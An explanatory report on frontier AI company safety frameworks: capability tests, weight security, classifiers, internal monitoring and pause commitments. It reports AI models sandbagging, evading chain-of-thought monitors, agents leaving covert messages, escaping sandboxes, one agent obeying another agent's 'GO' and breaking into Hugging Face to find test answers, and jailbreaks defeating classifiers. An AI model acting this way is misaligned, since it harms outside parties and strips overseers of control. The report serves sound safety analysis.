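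The cautious rule can delay or restrict a harmless model. It also becomes harder to satisfy as models improve, since a test that every new model passes can no longer rule out that a model has reached the threshold. For the Critical level in biology, OpenAI therefore introduced three new tests based on unpublished experiments and kept an older one. Astra fell short of the indicative threshold on all four. On one of them, its best score was 0.45 against a threshold of 0.75. But OpenAI says it is difficult to set thresholds for the new tests, and it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. If those experts' estimates were too high, a dangerous model could fall short of the thresholds.

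METR reports that G42 presumes its model is below a threshold if it scores lower on public tests than another company's model that is definitively below that threshold. This saves a smaller developer a lot of work, but the comparison is only fair if both companies tried equally hard to elicit their models' abilities.

### The UK institute's test of Astra

In December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, the hardest cyber range it had built. A range is a simulated computer network that a model tries to break into without human help. Zero Energy imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI built the range with the security firm SpecterOps and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI had deliberately left a way into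 its earlier ranges, but it left none into Zero Energy.

| Model | Runs in which it succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The five hours in Constantin's headline was the time GPT-6.2 Astra took in its fastest run. The model succeeded in all twelve runs, which, at the usual 95% confidence level, is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%.

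AISI ran the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) cautions that the results do not reflect what the models do in public use. Disabling the safeguards is the right setup for testing a threshold, because the threshold concerns what the model is able to do. Separate tests of the safeguards are needed to find out whether a criminal could get the same help from the released product.

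Other conditions make the result harder to apply to real companies. The network had automated defences but no security team watching for intruders, so the test could not show whether the models would escape notice. It was smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users. The models had no internet access, which may have held them back. Through a setup error, AISI also gave them more access to internal systems than it intended, though no login details. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that they effectively started as attackers who already had a foothold.

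The test is therefore strong evidence that both Astra models can move through a well-protected network on their own once they have some access. It is much weaker evidence about whether they could get in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version. It still considers the result support for OpenAI's Critical rating, because the models planned and carried out a new kind of attack when given only a broad goal. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

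A safety margin can also disappear quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, never succeeded, and GPT-6 Astra, released in September, succeeded in every completed run. A developer that looked only at passes and failures would have had no warning, so partial scores help. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish an easier AISI range. It finished in only 3 of 10 attempts, but AISI also reported that it completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. Sol's failures are not conclusive either, because AISI thinks the model might have succeeded with more time or different prompts.

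### Models that can recognise a test

All of these methods assume that a model performs as well in a test as it would for an attacker. A model that recognises a test could deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Tests often contain clues that a model could use to recognise them. In April 2026, AISI put an AI agent in an isolated test environment, and the agent identified the institute by name and inferred who was operating it. OpenAI dropped one biology test partly because some versions of its models had worked out from a label in the test software that each problem had a single right answer.

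When OpenAI told Astra to underperform, the model did so without being detected, even by monitors designed to catch such sandbagging. Astra is also much better than earlier models at controlling its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read. OpenAI tested this by asking models to follow odd rules in their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. When the reasoning was about a thousand tokens (short pieces of text) long, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking.

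Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, so it shows an ability more than an inclination. But OpenAI also saw some cases in which Astra tried to evade monitoring simply because it was aware of being monitored.

Sandbagging weakens evidence that a model is safe, but not evidence that it is dangerous, since a model that breaks into a network has shown that it can. In the earlier example, if models hid the ability so well that the tests caught it only 20% of the time, about a quarter of the models that passed would be dangerous. A company using the cautious rule would then have to put safeguards on nearly every capable model, regardless of its scores.

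The problem is worse for tests of how a model chooses to behave. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and left them a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Astra may be better behaved, or it may be better at recognising when it is being tested. OpenAI acknowledges that such awareness limits what can be concluded from the result.

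Testers can check for sandbagging, in which a model hides an ability, by training the model further on a task, which may bring the ability out, and by reading records of what it did. AISI has compared ten ways of detecting sandbagging. Reading the records also helps testers catch models that get high scores by cheating. AISI found cheating in every one of its cyber capability evaluations.

### Methods that companies share

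The Frontier Model Forum published *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* in March 2025, an early step towards a common way of reporting biological tests. A full report lets outsiders check the work, but it could also help an attacker, and published test questions can end up in the training data of later models.

Companies also use some of the same tests and testers. Anthropic has used LAB-Bench, a public set of biology questions that also appears in the computer-based uplift study. SecureBio, a nonprofit, evaluated Astra's biological abilities and helped xAI develop its own biology test. AISI has made Inspect, its software for running tests, free for anyone to use. When OpenAI found that the public grading software for a hacking test could misjudge answers, it wrote an improved version and reported the change to the test's maintainer.

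Two companies' scores on the same test are not necessarily comparable, because each company chooses the tools, the number of attempts and the computing power. OpenAI advises against directly comparing scores even between its own successive system cards. An outside tester can hold these conditions constant across companies. AISI has so far published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, but expects to test other developers' models in future.

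## Safeguards against theft, misuse and accidents inside the company

Once a company decides that a model may be dangerous, it has to stop thieves from taking the weights, customers from using the model to cause harm, and the model itself from doing damage while staff train and test it. Weight security comes first because a filter on the company's servers can't stop someone who runs a stolen copy elsewhere.

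### Security of the weights

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the benefit of its training without paying for it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the nonprofit research organisation RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 methods an attacker might use to steal weights. The methods range from exploiting out-of-date software to bribing employees to staging a military takeover. The researchers defined five security levels according to the attackers each could probably stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

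| RAND level | Attackers it can probably stop | Examples of measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, basic limits on who can reach sensitive files |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic or moderate-effort attacks | Weights stored only on servers, monitoring of copies, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and company insiders | Access only through software that makes copying hard, approval by several people, two independent layers of security |
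| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, no other devices near the equipment |

Level 5 should stop even the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

The hardware limit on outgoing data in level 4 works because frontier models are so large. Suppose a model's weights take up 2 terabytes. At 1 gigabyte per second, a thief could copy them in about 33 minutes. If the hardware let out only 1 megabyte per second, copying would take 23 days, which gives the security team much longer to notice. Answers to customers are mostly text, which is far smaller, so the limit need not interrupt the service.

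Level 2 leaves out insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks for a company at that level. Level 3 covers insiders, as well as attackers who know of software flaws unknown to the company or who have studied the system for longer than the people who built it.

Security levels rest more on expert judgement than on measurement. RAND asked its experts to score, from 1 to 5, how likely each kind of attacker was to succeed with each method against an average technology company. They agreed more about amateurs and criminals than about states, whose best operations rarely become public. Each score also covers only a single operation, and the risk grows with repeated attempts. If a company's defences stopped a hypothetical 95% of operations and 20 groups each tried once, there would be a 64% chance that at least one succeeded. Level 3 calls for companies to hire experts to attack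 their systems, but a hired team cannot reproduce everything a foreign intelligence agency might do. RAND warns that its lists of measures are not a compliance standard.

The next table shows what five companies aimed for in the frameworks that METR compared in December 2025. Some have since changed their wording.

| Company | When the protection applies | What it should withstand |
|---|---|---|
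| Google DeepMind | The model reaches a threshold for weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation | RAND level 2 |
| Google DeepMind | AI has substantially sped up AI progress | RAND level 3 |
| Google DeepMind | AI can do the work of any of Google's AI research teams | RAND level 4, as a recommendation for the whole field |
| Anthropic | The model needs the company's ASL-3 security standard | Criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, employees and untargeted state hacking |
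| Microsoft | The model is high-risk | Most cybercrime groups and insiders |
| xAI | At all times, for critical model information | A motivated attacker without state backing |
| G42 | The model approaches abilities that could help state programmes | Concerted attempts with state support |

Anthropic's list of attackers is close to RAND's level 3, and in version 3.4 of its policy Anthropic promises to maintain or improve the same protections. G42 has the most ambitious target in the table, but it describes its next level in nearly the same words, so it is hard to tell what that level would add. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists practices for High models, such as layered defences, access management and audits, rather than a RAND level.

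Neither Google DeepMind nor Anthropic promises to reach level 4 alone. Google DeepMind thinks the whole field must adopt it. Anthropic recommends roughly level 4 to any developer whose model could help create novel biological weapons or automate key research. One argument for acting together is that when several developers have similar models, a state can steal from the least secure one. This argument is much weaker when one company is clearly ahead, because its weights are then the most worth stealing.

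Companies do not publish the level they have reached. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, guessed that most frontier developers were finishing level 2 and moving into level 3, with perhaps a few starting on parts of level 4. If that is still roughly right, a determined state could probably steal most frontier models.

Securing the weights doesn't protect everything a thief might want. An employee can pass on some training methods in a brief conversation. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* proposes five similar levels for protecting such knowledge. A rival can also train a model to imitate another model's answers. To prevent this, xAI has measures against large-scale copying of its models' reasoning.

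### Limits on what users can do

Most companies combine several safeguards against misuse. They train the model to refuse dangerous requests. They also use separate programs, called classifiers, to screen requests before the model answers them or answers before the user sees them. Staff and automated systems monitor accounts, since a series of requests can be suspicious even when no single request is. Some companies also run bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report weaknesses.

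Refusal training, classifiers, account monitoring and bug bounties each make up for a weakness in another. Refusal training is part of the model, so fixing a gap means retraining it. A company can replace a classifier in a released product without changing the model. Classifiers judge the content they are given, and account monitoring can catch misuse they miss. Bug bounties help the company find weaknesses before criminals do.

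Companies also differ in what they try to block. xAI looks for bottlenecks, the steps an attacker would find hardest to do without, and concentrates its safeguards there. This could leave most of biology open to students and researchers, but the approach depends on xAI having picked the right steps. Amazon starts earlier, by removing training data that could lead to unsafe behaviour. It also trains its models to resist customers' attempts to undo the safety training.

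Anthropic published one of the more detailed measurements of how well classifiers work in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong, Mu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wrote rules describing allowed and forbidden content, used a language model to generate examples of each, and trained classifiers on the examples. They then sent 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past safeguards, to a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

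| | Without classifiers | With classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks that succeeded | 86% | 4.4% |
| Extra refusals of ordinary requests | – | 0.38 percentage points |
| Extra computing needed to run the model | – | 23.7% |

The classifiers stopped about 95% of the jailbreaks that would otherwise have worked, but the company in the earlier risk-tolerance example needed to stop 99.5%. The two figures are only loosely comparable, since machine-written prompts may be easier or harder to block than a real attacker's.

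Account monitoring matters a great deal because closing an account can limit how many attempts someone makes. If each attempt had an independent 4.4% chance of success, someone whose account the company closed after three attempts would have about a 13% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 59% for someone who could make twenty.

The increase in refusals was small enough to be due to chance, but at that rate a service with 10 million requests a day would wrongly refuse 38,000 more of them. If one request in 100,000 were dangerous, the classifiers would block about 95 of those a day, so only about one blocked request in 400 would come from someone with bad intentions. The company therefore could not reasonably close an account because of a single block.

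People can also devise attacks that a fixed set of test prompts doesn't include. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration of the system, and within a week one participant had found a universal jailbreak, a single approach that worked on all the challenge's forbidden questions.

Anthropic still uses these results as a minimum. In version 3.4 of its policy, it promises classifiers "at least as robust as" the original ones for models that could help make known chemical or biological weapons. Its classifiers have since become less disruptive for ordinary users. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a newer system that refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Anthropic also wants its own testers to become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounties combined, which would make it less dependent on outsiders to discover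 that a classifier has stopped working.

### Models inside the company

Classifiers on a public product don't cover a model that staff are still testing. Early frameworks offered much less protection for these internal models. Internal deployment is not among the nine elements METR used to compare them. G42's levels of protection against misuse covered only products for outside customers. Apart from security controls, OpenAI required safeguards during development only for models that reached its Critical level.

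Google DeepMind was a partial exception because it required a review of the safety case for models that reached its thresholds for AI research, both before release and before any large-scale internal deployment. California's law now requires large developers to describe how they review their safeguards before using a frontier model extensively inside the company.

Internal use was easier to overlook when a model mostly answered employees' questions. An agent that can run programs for days can also act on the company's systems without anyone asking it to.

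### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model could exploit software flaws. It ran the models as agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers with no direct internet access. It had switched off the filters it uses for customers.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents were supposed to work separately but began leaving one another messages in a shared service that supplied software packages. They then exploited flaws in that service to reach the internet. Some inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to the test. Between 10 and 13 July, they used previously unknown flaws and login details they had found online to break into parts of Hugging Face's systems. They downloaded four private code repositories and obtained some internal data.

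About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, and about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), as reported in the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI for the investigation.

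The agents were trying to pass the test, and no one had told them to attack another company. Part of the test may have been impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the incident. Some agents declined to take part in the attack. One recognised that it was arguably unauthorised, but went ahead after receiving a "GO" message from another agent.

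OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. An internal team noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to agents that were using the package service to communicate and to move through the network, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. In early July, the agents' activity crashed the service. OpenAI took it offline, fixed the flaws it knew of and resumed testing on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI did not detect the activity that led it to discover the break-in until 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended.

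Other developers have had similar trouble. Anthropic found evidence that its models had breached real systems during evaluations, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Meta disclosed models escaping their sandboxes, and that AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in its cyber tests, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. These actions included attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into a public software project.

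### What OpenAI had changed by August

OpenAI announced new safeguards on 18 August and gave more detail in the technical report eight days later. It told reporters the changes were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Astra's possible Critical rating was another reason. OpenAI paused some training while it made the changes.

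Much of that work concerned isolation. High-risk code from a model must now run inside a virtual machine that limits its access to the host computer. Two separate sets of network controls surround the virtual machine, so an agent that gets past one still faces the other. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the shared services that agents can reach, because agents got out through one of them in July. It applies the strictest requirements to Astra and all cyber-related work.

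Before the incident, OpenAI monitored its models mostly when they were working as coding agents for staff or going through the largest training runs. It now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in an evaluation or in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks.

OpenAI describes a system with several stages, in which small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token. They pass anything worrying to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any reasoning it has written down. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity.

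A second 30-minute limit applies to the most serious alerts, such as a likely breach of a critical security boundary. These alerts page the safety, security and research teams. If the teams cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. If both steps took the full time, an agent could continue for an hour after the system first detected the problem. OpenAI eventually wants severe cases to trigger an automatic shutdown, and is working on a way to end tests when nobody answers the page.

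The monitoring requires roughly 20% as much computing as running the models it covers, so a test that needed 1,000 chips to run the agents would need about 200 more to watch them. This is a substantial burden for a company short of chips, and it gives an advantage to a rival that skips monitoring.

OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. However, OpenAI had improved those monitors using what it learned from the investigation, so they may do less well on an incident that looks different. A page alone would not have been enough either. The staff who responded on 27 June had already traced the activity to the right test, and they let it continue. The rule for the most serious alerts may therefore matter more than the better monitors, because it makes stopping the default when staff are unsure.

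Monitors that read a model's reasoning also depend on how much the model writes down. Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) reports that Astra appears to write down less of its reasoning than earlier models. The detectors that inspect internal activity don't need written reasoning, but the investigators that follow up on their warnings have less evidence without it. OpenAI treats alignment, rather than monitoring, as its main protection for released models, according to a passage of the Astra system card quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical commentary on the model. Alignment means training the model to behave as its developers intend.

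After the incident, OpenAI ran its models on the same kind of test with the instructions and surrounding software that it uses for ChatGPT customers. This inexpensive measure reduced their tendency to attack systems outside the test more than a hundredfold. But a company testing the most a model can do can't turn on every safeguard that holds it back. Isolation and monitoring are more useful in such tests because they contain the model without making it appear less capable.

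According to the technical report, OpenAI is also writing rules for responding to incidents, including which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or approve restarting it. It is also building tools to halt every test of a given type across the company at once. Much of this was unfinished in August.

### Which measures are common

Restricting access to model weights is close to standard. In December 2025, Naver was the only one of the twelve companies METR covered whose framework did not describe weight security. Companies also commonly train models to refuse harmful requests and automatically screen requests or answers, but they rarely publish figures on how well these safeguards work. Fewer companies name the attackers their security should stop, and fewer still tie their security targets to RAND's security levels.

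Safeguards for internal deployment vary much more. Google DeepMind reviews a safety case before some large-scale internal uses. Anthropic plans to log all its critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour by employees and models. It also recommends that developers whose models can automate key research adopt internal controls that even the chief executive cannot bypass. OpenAI requires monitoring of training runs and tests in which its most capable models use tools. Of the three, only OpenAI has published both a time limit for pausing after a grave alert and an estimate of what the monitoring costs.

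## Promises to pause, and what companies do if competitors do not

A company's framework may require it to stop developing or releasing a model if it cannot make its safeguards strong enough in time. In METR's comparison of twelve frameworks, nine had conditions for halting a release and eight had conditions for halting development. A company that delays a release loses some sales of a finished model. Halting development is usually more expensive because it also delays later models while rivals keep training theirs.

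### Who can stop the work, and what restarts it

The entries for Microsoft and G42 in this table come from their 2025 frameworks.

| Company | What stops, and when | Who decides | What lets it resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Release of a High model without adequate safeguards; development of a Critical one | Leadership, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group | For a release, safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk; for development, a specification of the safeguards needed |
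| Google DeepMind | Release of a model that has reached a Critical Capability Level | A corporate governance body | The body finds the safety case adequate |
| Microsoft | Development and deployment, if Microsoft finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate | Executive officers or their delegates | Better ways of reducing the risk |
| G42 | Deployment or development, if G42 cannot reach the level of protection it requires | An internal governance board | Reaching that level |
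| Anthropic | Work on models that can automate AI research, in two competitive situations | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | A strong safety argument, parity with careful rivals, or the loss of Anthropic's lead |

In all five companies, insiders decide whether to pause, relying largely on the company's own tests and view of its safeguards. Microsoft has to stop only after concluding that it can't sufficiently mitigate a risk, so if its executives overestimated a filter, they would continue. OpenAI can resume developing a Critical model once it has specified the safeguards it needs, which is easier than showing that they work.

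Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, chose a trigger that leaves less to judgement. It said it would halt development if its models scored above a set threshold on coding tests before the company had prepared tests for dangerous abilities.

Until February 2026, Anthropic had one of the strictest commitments, which was not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever other developers did.

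### Clauses that depend on competitors

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements for that kind of risk. It must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

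In February 2026, Anthropic separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company says that, acting alone, it "cannot commit to following" those recommendations.

Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. Its thresholds had proved more ambiguous than it expected. In biology, for example, its tests did not show whether the risk was low or high, which made a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act. Federal politics had also turned towards competitiveness and growth. Finally, some of the safeguards Anthropic expected to need for later models might be impossible for one company to build.

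An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations.

| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | What it promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no rival will soon have a model as capable as its own | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every rival with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed those rivals' overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it does |
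| Strong evidence that a rival has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The promises to delay apply only to models that have crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. Neither promise would apply to a model that could help people make biological weapons but could not automate AI research.

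The appendix also leaves out the situation that Anthropic says it is preparing for, a close race in which at least one rival is careless. In that situation, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. If it went ahead partly because rivals' models were already dangerous, it would have to publish a comparison with those rivals, explain the benefits of continuing and describe its efforts to get regulation. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors, would have to approve.

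Anthropic may not be far from the threshold. METR found in November 2026 that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). That finding would not be enough by itself, because Anthropic said in July that it would not count the threshold as crossed if progress was much faster than it would be without AI tools but the overall pace was constant or slowing.

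### Whether stopping alone reduces the risk

Anthropic bases its argument on the combined risk from all developers. It says that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would no longer be able to do safety research on the most capable models.

A pause by one developer lowers the total risk unless it makes the others dangerous enough to cancel the gain. Suppose, using invented numbers, that five developers each add an independent 10% chance of catastrophe. The chance that all five avoid one is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the total risk is about 41%. If one developer stops and the others do not change, the total risk falls to about 34% (1 − 0.9⁴). To cancel that gain, the risk from each of the other four would have to rise considerably, from 10% to about 12.3%.

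The result changes if the developer that stops is much safer than the rest. If it adds a risk of only 2% and the others add 10% each, its stopping lowers the total risk from 35.7% to 34.4%. That reduction disappears if the risk from each of the others rises to just 10.5% or so. The argument for carrying on is therefore strongest for the safest company, but a company is a poor judge of whether it is the safest.

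There is little evidence on whether a pause would make rivals more dangerous, and Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen". The best indirect evidence is that companies copy one another. OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon followed Anthropic in publishing frameworks, and some companies later added similar filters for biological weapons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes one way this happens in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He says he asks new recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take more interest in the practice.

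A company that stopped might lose some of this influence. But Amodei concedes that a company can still raise standards when it is behind, though less powerfully, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Rivals might also copy a pause. If the other four developers each cut their risk to 9% by being more careful, the total risk would fall to 31%.

The case for continuing looks stronger if the outcome depends only on who builds a very powerful AI first. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines an 80% chance of a good outcome if Anthropic is first and a 60% chance if anyone else is. If Anthropic has a 40% chance of being first, the overall chance of a good outcome is 68%, and it falls to 60% if Anthropic drops out. In this calculation a careful developer lowers the risk by competing, whereas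 in the earlier one every developer adds to it. People who disagree about pausing alone may be disagreeing about which calculation is closer to the truth.

### Falling standards and empty promises

Critics of competitor clauses fear that they let standards fall across the industry. Suppose OpenAI's filter stops 99% of dangerous requests and a careless rival's stops 50%. OpenAI could lower its requirement substantially and still be more protective than the rival. If every company had the same clause, the least careful developer would set the minimum for all of them.

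OpenAI's condition about overall risk should prevent the worst of this, but several companies could each decide that their own contribution was small even when the combined increase was large. Anthropic partly addresses this problem by promising to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from rivals' models.

The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) objects more broadly in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic pushes others to race by racing to the frontier itself to raise standards there. He considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate.

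Anthropic's promises also depend on facts about its rivals, and it admits that in many cases it will not have enough information to tell which situation applies. Rivals keep their unreleased models secret, so "clear evidence" that nobody else is close could be rare.

The reply is that a promise nobody would keep is worse, because governments might put off legislation in the expectation that companies would stop on their own, and rivals might plan around a pause that never came. Anthropic says it could have kept its old structure by defining the later safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. Its example is RAND's security level 5, which RAND calls "currently not possible".

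This is a good reason to stop promising safeguards that a company can't build, but a weaker reason to stop promising a pause, because a company can still decide not to train a model that it can't protect from the most capable states. Anthropic's original policy promised such a pause, as GovAI points out. Anthropic's case for dropping that commitment therefore rests mostly on the claim that pausing while competitors continue would make the world less safe, which has little evidence behind it.

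### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

OpenAI paused some of its own work twice in the summer of 2026. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, it immediately paused the use of frontier models in research runs that could execute code or reach the internet through tools, and it checked each run before letting it resume. On 7 August, it paused some internal work with Astra because the model might have reached the Critical cyber threshold.

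On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to deploy, which gave it time to improve its security and monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run and a significant amount of work with Astra were still on hold. Safety and alignment research was due to move to the new systems first. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety.

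OpenAI paused without any agreement that its rivals would stop too, and says the security work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Anthropic did not join the pause. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might call for one. The article also pointed out that neither company was stopping altogether.

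The episode is good evidence that a leading company will unilaterally pause some work for a short time, but weaker evidence that one would hold back for months while a rival overtook it. OpenAI had an unusually strong reason to act, since its agents had just attacked another company. It released Astra only 27 days after announcing that the model might be Critical. Two weeks is also too short to tell whether a pause leads rivals to take more risks.

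OpenAI said it would resume its largest run after smaller-scale training and tests had provided "more evidence of alignment", but it did not specify in its announcement how much evidence would be enough. Outsiders therefore could not judge whether it restarted too soon.

OpenAI paused again in September, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). In a 30 November essay, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman wrote that the company had stopped training and evaluating its top models "at a real competitive cost". They did not name any outside body that had verified this.

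### Proposals to slow down together

If companies fear stopping alone, they could agree to slow down at the same time. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement urging the US government to support an international framework able to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The Decoder reports that they argued that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Anthropic also endorsed the statement as a company, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

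In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed how this might work. Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down now: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face incident had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He argued that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but that researchers can learn a great deal about what can go wrong from today's models.

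Amodei's plan has three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, common limits among companies in democracies, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. The second would need government support, partly because of competition law. Amodei wanted to give companies enough time to make their models safe and outsiders time to confirm it, but he did not propose halting training or technical progress.

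Karpf (2026) reported in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, both responded favourably. Karpf doubted that the industry should be allowed to police itself, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public.

Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The Straits Times reports that the delay let the company move staff to security and monitoring and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Anthropic also said it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei recommends that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

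Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and be using the time to refine them, as it would have done anyway.

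Two publications estimate how long such measures would delay more powerful AI: *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026). Both use a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so their results are not independent. The table shows the estimated delays.

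| Measure | Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait (60–90 days for Lifland) | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days |

Lifland estimates that the six-week delay in pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

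These delays slow progress only modestly because research continues in the meantime. If a new model would make research 20% faster, waiting 14 days to use it loses only about 2.3 days of progress, since researchers still have the previous model. The losses add up over successive models. Similarly, a company that postpones a pretraining run by six weeks can spend that time improving its methods, so the run starts later but produces a better model.

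Amodei has written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would provide about a third of a year. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years. He wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China, and to resume slowly if the talks fail. Amodei considers stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares Anthropic's 14-day wait to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving near the edge of the Grand Canyon in thick fog.

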